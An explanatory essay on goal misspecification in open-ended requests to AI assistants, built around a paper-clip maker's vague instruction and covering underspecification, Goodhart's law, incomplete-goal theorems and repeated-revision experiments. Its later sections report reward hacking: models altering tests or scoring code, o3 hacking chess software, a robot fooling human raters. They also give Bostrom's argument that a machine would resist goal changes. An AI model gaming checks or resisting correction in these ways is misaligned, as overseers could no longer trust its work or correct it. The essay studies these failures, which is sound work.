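# Goal misspecification in open-ended instructions to AI assistants, and staying on the intended task over a long conversation

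## The request, the aim behind it, and the conversation

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which developers train first to predict the next word in a vast body of text and then to give useful replies. The instruction is what the user writes to the assistant, and the intended aim is the result she wants it to bring about. Most instructions are short and cover only part of the aim, so the assistant has to infer the rest. If it infers wrongly, it pursues a goal that differs from what the user wanted, which is called goal misspecification.

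Suppose the owner of a small stationery firm types "Help me make more or better paper clips" to an AI assistant. Customers have been returning boxes because the clips slip off stacks of 20 sheets, and her budget is fixed. She mentions neither fact. She has been thinking about the returns all week, so the request seems complete to her.

An assistant with only the sentence to go on could reply with a plan for a second shift at the factory. The firm would then make more paper clips, just as she asked, and more boxes would come back. The sentence leaves out her purpose, which is to end the returns. It also doesn't define "better". She means a clip that holds 20 sheets, but someone else could mean a shinier finish or a lower cost per box. There are also limits on the means, such as the budget. Some are limits she would never think to list, for instance that the new clip should not tear the paper,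 or that nobody should write to her customers before she has seen the letter.

She also hasn't said when to stop. Once the clips hold and customers keep the boxes, a little more grip doesn't help her. Putting a number in the request does not always fix this problem. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells a thought experiment in which a very powerful machine has the goal of making exactly one million paper clips. It makes them, but because it can never be completely certain of its count, it keeps building equipment to count them again.

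A longer instruction would help, but it could hardly be complete. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, told Quanta Magazine that when people are asked what they want from a self-driving car, they answer "collision avoidance". A car that puts safety above everything else drives too slowly and brakes so much that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

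### Underspecification and ambiguity

An instruction is underspecified when it omits information that the assistant needs to do the task as the user wants it done. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) emphasise that the omission leaves open several behaviours that are each valid but inconsistent with one another. Their example is a travel assistant whose developer has written a page of directions about tone, tailored advice and not taking bookings. A user asks it for a seven-day trip to China in July. Neither the developer nor the user has mentioned visas or the weather, and only some models will bring them up.

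Models fill many gaps in instructions correctly, so an omission is sometimes harmless. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, and checked how often three models met the other half anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as a warning about bad weather. Newer models probably guess more of the requirements correctly. But a guess can only draw on what is usual, so even a more capable model could not infer the stack of 20 sheets, which is a fact about one firm's customers.

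Whether an instruction is underspecified depends on its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats a request to an assistant that can act as standing for a sequence of concrete actions. The request is underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not determine which sequence the user intends. If the stationery maker had first pasted in her returns report and her budget, the same eight-word request would have been far better specified.

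*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification exactly for problems with one right answer. Let Ω be the set of all situations that fit what the user has said so far, and let Y be what the assistant has to determine. Y is known if it has the same value in every situation in Ω. Otherwise, the problem is underspecified. Its degree, k, is the size of the smallest set of further facts that would settle Y whatever those facts turned out to be.

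In a simplified version of the clip problem, for example, customers complain either of rust or of slipping, and the firm either can or cannot afford thicker wire. If the complaint is rust, the firm should use a new coating. If it is slipping, the firm should use thicker wire if it can afford it, and otherwise bend its present wire into a tighter shape. The two facts together always settle the matter, but neither is sure to do so alone, so k = 2. One question is enough if the complaint turns out to be rust, because the budget then doesn't matter. Real requests are looser, since several quite different plans might satisfy the stationery maker, and nobody could compute k for the sentence she typed. The definition is still useful as a way to check whether the facts the assistant lacks would change what it should do.

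Ambiguity is a different fault, in which an instruction can be read as asking for two or more different things. "More or better" might mean that she would be happy with either, or that she wants advice on which she needs. "Make" could come from a manufacturer or from a hobbyist with pliers. Resolving these ambiguities still leaves gaps, because an assistant that knows a manufacturer wants better clips doesn't yet know in what way they should be better.

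Researchers draw the line between underspecification and ambiguity in different places. Huang and colleagues confine underspecification to missing facts about the case and put all doubt about the user's intent under ambiguity. This works for logic puzzles but less well for open requests, where the standard for "better" is part of the intent and the user has left it out. The wider definition above suits those requests better. Their remark on detection holds under either definition. An omission is harder to notice than competing readings, which are visible in the wording. The user seldom knows what information the model lacks, and the model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer confidently without mentioning it.

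People leave things out even when their only job is to pass everything on. An appendix to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave hired annotators complete instructions and asked them to reproduce these through a chat interface. The annotators conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. The stationery maker does not even have complete instructions to copy from.

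### When the goal itself is wrong

An underspecified request does no harm if the assistant fills the gaps as the user would have. It becomes misspecification when the goal the assistant pursues, either as stated or as the assistant interprets it, differs from the user's aim. If the assistant takes "better" to mean "cheaper per box" and tries to save wire, it is pursuing a misspecified goal.

A clear request can also specify the wrong goal. Suppose she had typed "Raise output by 10% by March within the present budget". That request is complete and unambiguous, but the goal is still wrong because output was never the problem.

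The term comes from the design of machine-learning systems. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what she writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). In their example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug within a certain time without damaging the mug or anything else. She writes a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The formula is a proxy, a stated or measurable goal that stands in for the intended aim and covers only part of it.

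The scheme fits the stationery maker fairly well: her aim is the ideal, her sentence is the design, and the assistant's plan reveals how it interpreted the sentence. One large difference is that a training procedure applies a formula exactly as written, while a language model has learned a good deal about what people usually mean. An assistant can use that knowledge to make up for a poor instruction, though it can also misread a good one as a result.

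Goal misgeneralization produces similar behaviour from a different cause. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a numerical reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right. One program earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot took the correct route, and the program earned reward by following it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong route, the program followed that bot too. It still steered well around the obstacles, but it kept losing points even though it could observe the losses.

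The researchers count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new situation and its behaviour fits some other goal. When they turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and pursued no particular goal, so that failure did not qualify. They do not claim that the system contains a desire, or even an internal representation of the goal.

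*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an even simpler case, in which a program is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. The program instead learns to run to the end of the level, which coincided with getting the coin during training. The paper also notes that the two faults can occur together, when a system is given a poor objective and then generalizes it badly.

Language models can show this pattern too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, ten sample dialogues about sums with exactly two unknown letters. In each dialogue, the model asks for the value of each letter and then answers. When the next sum had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?", although the written instructions were to answer once it had every value. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

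If developers rewarded an assistant only for solving a client's real problem, but the solution in every factory example it saw was to raise output, it might still recommend a second shift to the stationery maker after she had explained that her clips were slipping. To her, this would look just like misspecification. A better-worded request can correct a wrong goal that came from her wording, but it may not correct one that came from training.

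### Where the paper clips come from

The paper-clip example is much older than chat assistants. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) is about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first uses paper clips to show that such a machine need not have humanlike motives, since its "sole goal" could be to manufacture as many of them as possible. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in the goal system, and the machine starts turning the earth, and then parts of space, into paper-clip factories. The machine's goal in this story comes from how it was built, not from a request someone typed.

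Later versions add a person who makes a request. In the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a user rewards a program for making as many paper clips as possible and forgets to add constraints such as not killing people. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the popular version in order to criticise it. In that version, John tells a superintelligent AI named Mary that he needs a bunch of paper clips, "Go get as many as you can", and Mary takes this literally. A plain-language request has replaced the formal objective, and the fault lies in the AI's literal reading of it rather than in the programming.

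Some of the meaning changed as the idea spread. *Squiggle maximizer formerly paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on the same site, credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the first mention of the idea and reports that he has said he intended a different lesson. In his version, the designers gave the machine some other goal, and its internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. That is much closer to goal misgeneralization than to a badly worded request.

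Giving an AI a sentence instead of an objective matters because a reader can work out what the writer meant. Bostrom suggested that people might enlist a superintelligence to find the "real intention of our request", and so lower the risk from clumsy wording. Whether following the literal wording would lead to disaster is a separate question; for the stationery maker, a wasted budget is more likely.

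### What the model reads

The stationery maker's conversation will probably continue past the first reply. Each message, from her or from the assistant, is a turn. The model keeps no memory between replies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each request to a model is "independent and stateless", so their software has to send the earlier messages along with the new one. OpenAI can also store the conversation and do this for them, but the model still has to read the earlier messages each time. When she sends her sixth message, the model reads eleven turns, her six and its own five, and then writes the twelfth.

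The context is all the text the model can read when it writes its next reply. It usually begins with a system prompt, a set of directions from the product's developer, such as the travel assistant's page about tone and bookings. If she is using an assistant on a wire supplier's website, the system prompt may contain rules about which products to recommend, and she may never see them.

An agent is an assistant that uses tools over many steps to do things like edit files or send mail, and whatever the tools return also goes into the context. An agent that misreads her request can order the wrong wire, while a chat assistant would only write a paragraph she could ignore.

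Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page from the company that makes Claude, gives the context limit as one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's larger-window models and 200,000 for the rest. It also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows. When a conversation outgrows the limit, software may summarise the earlier parts, and a chat interface may drop the oldest messages first, starting in her case with the request.

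Long before that point, the model is also reading its own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data on a flat chart, and three rounds later asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. With its old reply in the context, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new program and caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the old reply was left out.

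Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They took 2,973 finished conversations, from five models and six kinds of task, in which the user had given the requirements piece by piece. Models often do worse in this format than when they get everything at once. The researchers replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter context does not seem to be the reason. On a subset of the conversations, the researchers also tried repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies, and the gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word.

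The average is small because most replies do no harm. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that they picked because the model had done badly in them. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, but most replacements changed nothing. The user's messages stayed as recorded, so the experiment cannot show how a person would have responded to different replies.

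For the stationery maker, this means that an early guess by the assistant can affect its later replies. Say its first reply suggests a cheaper wire, and she ignores the suggestion and asks about bending machines. When she asks for a letter to her supplier ten turns later, the suggestion is still in the context and may well turn up in the letter.

She and the assistant therefore have two problems. First, they have to get the aim right from a sentence that leaves most of it out. Then the assistant has to keep to that aim as the conversation fills up with wire prices, half-finished plans and its own earlier suggestions, changing it only when she does.

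## Why carrying out the literal wording can defeat the aim

If the stationery maker wants more clips and better clips, and the assistant helps her only with "more", she can end up worse off than before she asked. Her instruction names some of the things she cares about and leaves out others, and they all compete for the same machines, money and time. Anyone who pursues the named part hard enough will take resources from the rest, since nothing in the instruction counts against doing so.

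Each step of this argument can fail. If half of her machines were idle, output could rise without loss of grip. If the assistant suggested one small change and stopped, it would shift few resources. The argument applies when resources are scarce and the assistant pursues the goal strongly.

### A hundred machine-hours

Suppose the firm has 100 machine-hours a week. It spends n hours on making more clips and g hours on improving their grip through slower bending and more testing. Suppose also that the true value of a week's work to the owner is the square root of n × g. The formula is invented, but it reflects her need for both quantity and grip, since the work is worth nothing to her if either n or g is zero.

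She starts with 40 hours on number and 60 on grip. The assistant reads "more" literally and keeps moving hours from grip to number.

| Hours on number (n) | Hours on grip (g) | Output compared with the start | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 60 | 100% | 49 |
| 50 | 50 | 125% | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 150% | 49 |
| 80 | 20 | 200% | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 250% | 0 |

The first ten hours help her a little, but the next ten cancel the gain. By the time output has doubled, she has lost almost a fifth of the value she started with, and at the end she has lost all of it. Output rises at every step, so a manager who watched only output would think the plan was working.

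Her request for "more" made sense at the start. With the hours split 40/60 between number and grip, one extra hour on number adds about 0.61 to the true value, and one hour less on grip takes away about 0.41. At 80/20, the extra hour adds only 0.25 and the lost hour takes away 1, so following the same request now lowers the true value.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The number of clips was a fair measure of how the firm was doing as long as nobody was making the clips grip less well to raise it.

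### The incomplete-goal theorem

Many formulas besides the one in the example would give this result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out the general conditions. In their model, a human (any designer) can change the world only through a robot (any AI agent). The human's utility U is a continuous function of L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with every attribute. Once the world is at that limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, b, below which it cannot fall.

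The human gives the robot a proxy goal that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then raises the proxy gradually until it can't raise it any further. In the machine-hours example, L is 2, J is 1, the constraint is n + g − 100 ≤ 0, and both floors are zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute that the goal omits is at its minimum. If the firm still spent one hour on grip, the robot could raise the proxy by moving that hour to number, so it would not have finished. The proof holds for any continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, so switching to another such formula over the same J attributes doesn't help.

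An attribute may still be good enough at its minimum. Suppose a contract requires the stationery maker to spend at least 40 hours a week on grip. Pursuing "more" as far as possible then ends at 60/40, and she is no worse off than when she started. If the contract guarantees only 20 hours, she ends at 80/20 and is worse off.

Their main theorem concerns losses of any size. Pick a level of utility u, as low as you like. Optimization is "u-costly" if pushing the proxy as far as it can go is certain to bring true utility down to u or lower. (If the proxy never settles, utility must at least keep returning to about that level or below it.) The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

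- For every u, the set of states that are feasible and have a utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- For every u, every continuous proxy that rises with its J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

Compactness means, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. This condition would fail if the true value of the week's work were n + g, because an hour would then be worth the same wherever the firm spent it. The firm could shift any number of hours without doing harm, so the theorem would not apply.

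It usually applies because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. The set is compact if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that U and C are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes and that the rate at which each attribute uses up the constraint stays above some positive minimum. The thousandth box of clips matters less to the stationery maker than the first, and something like this is probably true of most things people want.

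The paper gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all compete for users' limited attention. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality but leaves out diversity and well-being, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. When the researchers ran the model, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

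The theorem applies to a robot that treats the proxy as its whole goal and keeps optimizing it indefinitely. An assistant that writes one plan and stops is not doing that, and language models often understand what people mean well enough not to adopt the literal goal. Unlimited loss also follows only if the omitted attribute can get bad enough. The stationery maker's machine-hours can't go below zero, so her loss in the example stops growing at that point, but her debts or reputation could get much worse.

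### Two repairs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to make an incomplete goal useful. One is to have the goal refer to the full state of the world. In their model, the robot then raises the attributes in the proxy while holding all the others at their present level, so any gain is a real gain. The stationery maker could ask for "more clips, with the grip no worse than now".

In the example, this repair would prevent the firm from reallocating any hours. Every hour is in use, so if the firm keeps 60 on grip, it has none to add to number and can't make even the small improvement at 50/50. With ten idle hours, it could spend 50 on number and 60 on grip, for a value of about 55. A bigger difficulty, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, is that the robot has to avoid disturbing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The assistant would have to work out for itself that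 torn paper is among them.

The other repair lets the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the goal, replace it or switch the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because between two checks a robot could destroy a great deal of something the goal omits for a tiny rise in the proxy. Against the worst possible robot, the person does best to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

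The researchers therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it uses to raise the others. They prove that if the human puts the J currently most sensitive attributes into the goal, every rise in the proxy near the present state also raises true utility. The robot must work slowly enough for the human to step in before it leaves that region, and it must not interfere with her changing the goal. If she keeps choosing the goal this way, true utility keeps rising until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

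In the machine-hours example, number is the more sensitive attribute at 40/60, so "more" is the right goal. At 50/50 the two attributes are equally sensitive, and she should stop. If she had started at 80/20, the right goal would have been grip.

In the model, the two repairs together guarantee the best result, given further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, but neither does so alone. At each step, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one for the other while leaving everything else unchanged.

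A conversation can serve as the second repair. The stationery maker asks for more clips, reads a plan that moves ten hours, and replies, "That's enough, now look at the grip." But the conditions of the proof still matter. She has to see what is happening to both the grip and the output, and her new message has to override what the assistant was doing before. The assistant also must not change much between her messages, and an agent with access to the production schedule could move 40 hours overnight.

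The model also assumes that she knows her own utility and can see a loss as it happens, but in practice she may not discover the loss until the boxes come back.

### Meeting the wording without doing the work

In the machine-hours example, the firm does make more clips, but sometimes a system raises the measure without producing what anyone wanted. If the stationery maker asked for more boxes shipped per week, for instance, packing half as many clips in each box could double the figure. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers often call it reward hacking.

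A post published by DeepMind collects older cases from reinforcement learning. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the program for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the block was fairly hard, so the program turned it upside down instead. In another, designers wanted a program to finish the race quickly in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*. To help it learn, they gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones.

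Having people judge the results doesn't always keep a program on the intended aim. In a grasping task, people gave feedback on what they saw through a camera. The program learned to hover the robot hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to have grasped the object.

These were narrow programs that knew nothing about their designers' wishes. Recent language models know much more, and some of them still do it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, described cases from software development and AI research tasks it had given to models. Some models changed the tests or the scoring code, and others got hold of an answer that the scoring program used to check their work. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users wanted something else,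 so misunderstanding can't explain these failures.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering. It also cites a chess experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, when outmatched, hacked the game's software in 88% of runs. Two older chat models did so only after explicit nudging. On another test of 13 models, the rate was 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and zero for the newest Claude models. Making the test environment harder to exploit cut exploits by 87.7%. Most of these tasks have a score that a program can check, so the rates are weak evidence of how an assistant would treat a request for better paper clips.

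*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between proxy and aim in long programming jobs. An agent has to build a complete system from scratch. The systems range from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system, and the largest runs to 110,000 lines of code. One set of tests serves as the proxy, and a second, held-out set stands for the true objective. An agent that does well on the first set but badly on the second has satisfied the proxy without achieving the aim. The held-out tests are also a proxy, though a harder one to exploit.

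### The paper-clip catastrophe

Bostrom's machine, which turns the earth into paper-clip factories, is the extreme case of the machine-hours example. Everything people need to live can also be used to make clips, and the goal omits people. An incomplete goal leads to this outcome only if the machine is also extremely capable, has no stopping point, and resists correction.

Bostrom thinks that the first superintelligence could well have no rival and could block any attempt to interfere with its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence would not necessarily lead such a machine to reject a silly goal like making paper clips. Under what he calls the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine could be highly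 intelligent and still have making paper clips as its only final goal.

A goal of "as many as possible" has no stopping point. Resources are useful for almost any goal, and Bostrom expects that a machine able to build self-copying space probes could acquire them with very little effort. Such a machine would have reason to collect more even if each addition helped only slightly. He acknowledges that this may not hold for a machine that has weaker technology or competes with others of similar power.

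The last premise means that the person can't fix the problem by changing the goal. Bostrom argues that a machine whose goal is to make clips will expect fewer clips if someone changes that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. He lists exceptions, such as a machine that changes its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. He also claims more broadly that machines with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine this broader claim.

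Marklund and colleagues try to put the danger into mathematics. They consider goals that judge a system only by outcomes. A system that knows nothing about the world or about its designer's wishes is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A very capable system with an arbitrary goal does far worse, because it rearranges the world to suit that goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy P has to carry a minimum amount of information about the true goal R:

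I(R; P) ≥ D / p

The left side is that information, in bits. D is a statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the safety threshold and what a capable system would achieve with the best goal chosen blindly, plus half a standard deviation. D is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. For each outcome, a capable system has some chance of being able to bring it about if it tries, and p is the highest of those chances. If p is one in a million, the designer needs a million times as much information, because she has to supply fallbacks for all the outcomes that turn out to be impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

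The researchers give the example of a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a goal based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could fix either fault after seeing it, but the researchers worry that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

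The bound rests on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives the system no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the number stays huge if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. That condition seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable system could nearly always find some way to keep the lights on without hurting anyone, and if such groups are the right ones, p is close to 1 and the multiplier nearly disappears.

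### Targets, limits and weak systems

An obvious answer to Bostrom is to ask for a fixed number of clips. He replies in a footnote that a machine with a target of 32 would still recount its clips endlessly, as in the story of the million clips. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. This reply works only if nothing in the machine's goal counts against extra checks. A small penalty for each check, or a rule that 99% certainty is enough, would end the counting, so a finite target combined with a penalty does answer this part of the argument.

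The stationery maker's difficulty is choosing the target. If she asks for 10% more clips, the firm moves four hours and the true value rises to 49.6. If she asks for twice as many, it moves 40 hours and the true value falls to 40. Both targets are finite, and to tell which is better, she has to consider grip, which her request left out.

Another approach is to limit how strongly the system optimizes the proxy. Marklund and colleagues support this with a result they call Goldilocks' law. They prove that, however little information the proxy carries, there is some proxy and some level of optimization at which the system does better than one that has no information. The proof requires that the starting policies, which look equally good without any information, sometimes differ in their real value. Developers already do something similar when they keep a model close to its earlier version during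 training, or stop training early.

A designer can't use the law to work out which level of effort is right, and holding a system back also reduces the good it can do. Nor can a limit turn a bad goal into a good one, though it mainly helps by giving the owner time to notice the problem. If the firm may move only ten hours, the goal of "more" takes it from 40/60 to the best possible split. But if the firm had started at 60/40, moving even one hour towards number would have made things worse.

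The remaining objection is that real systems are too weak for this to happen. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) rejects Bostrom's catastrophe scenario because it depends on a machine rapidly improving its own ability to predict the world, and argues that such self-improvement has important limits. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden leap in capability, but it applies less to systems that become capable gradually because their developers keep training better ones.

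Marklund and colleagues agree that weak systems are safe under their conditions, because the catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. They also point out that developers usually freeze a model after training, so it is not explicitly maximizing an outcome-based goal when people use it. They consider it an open question whether the model might still behave as if it were. The objection therefore holds against the catastrophe for now, but weakness is poor long-term protection. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may exploit a slight error in the specification that a poorer one would never find.

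The smaller failure can happen even with an assistant of modest ability. The assistant only has to write a persuasive plan for moving 40 hours from grip to number that the stationery maker then follows.

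## Requests to make something better

Judging whether a change makes something better requires a standard for which qualities count and how much of one is worth giving up for another. A request for "more" can also mislead an assistant, but anyone can check whether more clips were produced in one week than in another.

Suppose the stationery maker's workshop has bent samples of three new clips to compare with the present one. The figures are invented.

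| Clip | Sheets it holds | Cost per box | Torn stacks per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinner wire | 10 | $0.32 | 0 |
| Present clip | 15 | $0.40 | 1 |
| Ridged wire | 22 | $0.46 | 2 |
| Thicker wire | 30 | $0.55 | 6 |

One clip is better than another by every standard only if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. No pair in the table meets that condition. Thicker wire grips better but costs more and tears more paper, so the choice depends on which of these someone cares about.

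The stationery maker wants a clip that holds 20 sheets, at the lowest cost and with the least tearing. The ridged wire best meets these criteria. She also knows when to stop, because a clip that holds 22 sheets already grips well enough. If her standard were simply "the more grip the better", the workshop could keep switching to thicker wire.

Her request doesn't say what counts as better or when to stop, so an assistant has to decide both. Several experiments show what models choose when someone keeps asking for something better.

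### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) used 50 problems from each of three areas: proposing a scientific idea in 100 to 200 words from a keyword, programming in Python, and hard competition mathematics. After a model's first answer, a script sent the answer back eleven times with a short request, for a total of 12 rounds.

Some requests were vague ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it"). Others were specific, asking for novelty or practicality in ideas, speed or readability in code, and more detail on each step or a different method in mathematics. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all well behind the best models of 2026. Unit tests checked the code. A Gemini model compared the mathematical answers with the known solutions and rated the ideas and the style of the code.

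The detailed results for code contradict the abstract's claim that gains come early in ideas and code. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B had their highest pass rates on the first answer, before anyone had asked for an improvement. Claude started at 90% in the runs that asked for speed. Both models' rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth round, and the weaker models declined early too.

Meanwhile, Claude's code grew to between 24 and 44 times its original number of lines under the vague requests, compared with about 14 times when the request was for speed and about 10 times when it was for readability. GPT-OSS-20B's code also grew more under the vague requests, by 22 to 34 times, than under the specific ones, by roughly 8 to 11 times. Llama's programs grew only four or five times under vague requests, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the model.

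When a request doesn't say what would count as better, a model may choose its own standard. In one problem, the task was to write a short program that labels every second mark on a chart's axis. Llama's first version passed the tests and scored 7 out of 10 for pragmatism, which measures whether a solution is on a sensible scale for the problem, and 8 for readability. The request said only "make it better", and nobody had complained that the chart was slow, but Llama rewrote the program to run faster, which is nearly always possible to some degree. It prepared the labels in advance, stored them, and repeatedly trimmed the loop. By the second version the scores had fallen to 2 and 3, and later they were mostly 1 and 2, though ten of the 12 versions still passed the tests.

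In mathematics, by contrast, Claude's accuracy averaged over all the requests rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the 12 rounds, and Llama's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking for more detail worked best, with final scores of 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama. Even the vague requests helped Llama, though its score varied with the wording, from about 44% for "make it better" to 34% for "improve it" and at most 16% for "refine it".

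The 82% figure is surprisingly high for a small model on problems the researchers chose for being difficult. It depends on one grading model, which read all 12 attempts together with the correct answer. Human checks of the grading would make it more credible.

The averages also don't show when a correct answer was later lost. On one problem where the request was "improve it", Claude reached the right answer in the third round, kept it through the sixth, and then went back to a wrong answer for the last six rounds. A user who stopped after four rounds would have had the right answer, but would have had no obvious reason to stop there without already knowing it.

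### What naming a quality does

Naming a quality tells the model what to improve, and in some cases that quality did improve. When Javaji and colleagues asked for more practical ideas, Claude's ideas reached nearly perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by the eighth round. When they asked for readable code, GPT-OSS-20B's readability score rose from 8.64 to 9.10. They also claim in the abstract that asking for speed worked, but they evaluated correctness, readability and pragmatism, and did not measure running time.

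When a request names only one quality to improve, the others can get worse. In one run, Claude started from the keyword "ocean currents" and was asked in each round to make the idea "more novel and surprising". It first proposed a swarm of tiny sensors that would draw energy from the water and map the currents. In the second round the sensors became engineered microbes, and in the third they became quantum-entangled organisms forming a single mind. By the twelfth, Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The originality score rose from 6 to 9, while the feasibility score fell from 5 to 1.

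A score of 1 is the lowest on the scale, as the theorem on incomplete goals would predict for a quality that the goal leaves out. The original task had asked for a feasible idea, but the repeated request mentioned only novelty. For the stationery maker, "make the grip better" is likewise a better request than "make it better", but repeating it often enough would still lead to thicker wire and torn paper. She needs to name the grip and say what must not get worse.

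The quality a request names must also serve the user's aim. In mathematics, "provide an alternative method" was as specific as a request for more detail, but it often left accuracy below 20%. A correct solution doesn't need an alternative, and trying a new method gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

### Improving an answer without the question

The experiment's main limitation is that, from the second round on, the model received only its own last answer and the short request. In an ordinary chat, the original task usually stays in the context.

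Javaji and colleagues chose this design to test whether a model can stay coherent without help from the original prompt, so the design itself caused models to forget the task. A program could easily lose a name or an output format that the tests required and that only the original problem mentioned. This may explain much of the sharp fall in correct code, but we can't tell from the results how much, because every request was tested in the same way.

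A later experiment with a newer model also sent back only the latest version, but had a very different outcome. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers for ten rounds. Every request repeated the full instructions, which were to improve clarity, coherence, conciseness and scientific style, preserve all claims, methods and numbers, and leave any sentence that was already optimal unchanged.

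The revisions soon died down. The researchers measured each one by the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. At the model's default setting, the average distance at round t closely followed this curve:

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

The first term shrinks by about 60% each round. The second is a floor of 0.7% of the text, which covers small edits such as a moved comma or a changed hyphen. The researchers count a text as settled when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of it and leave its length almost the same. All 50 abstracts settled, on average after two or three rounds.

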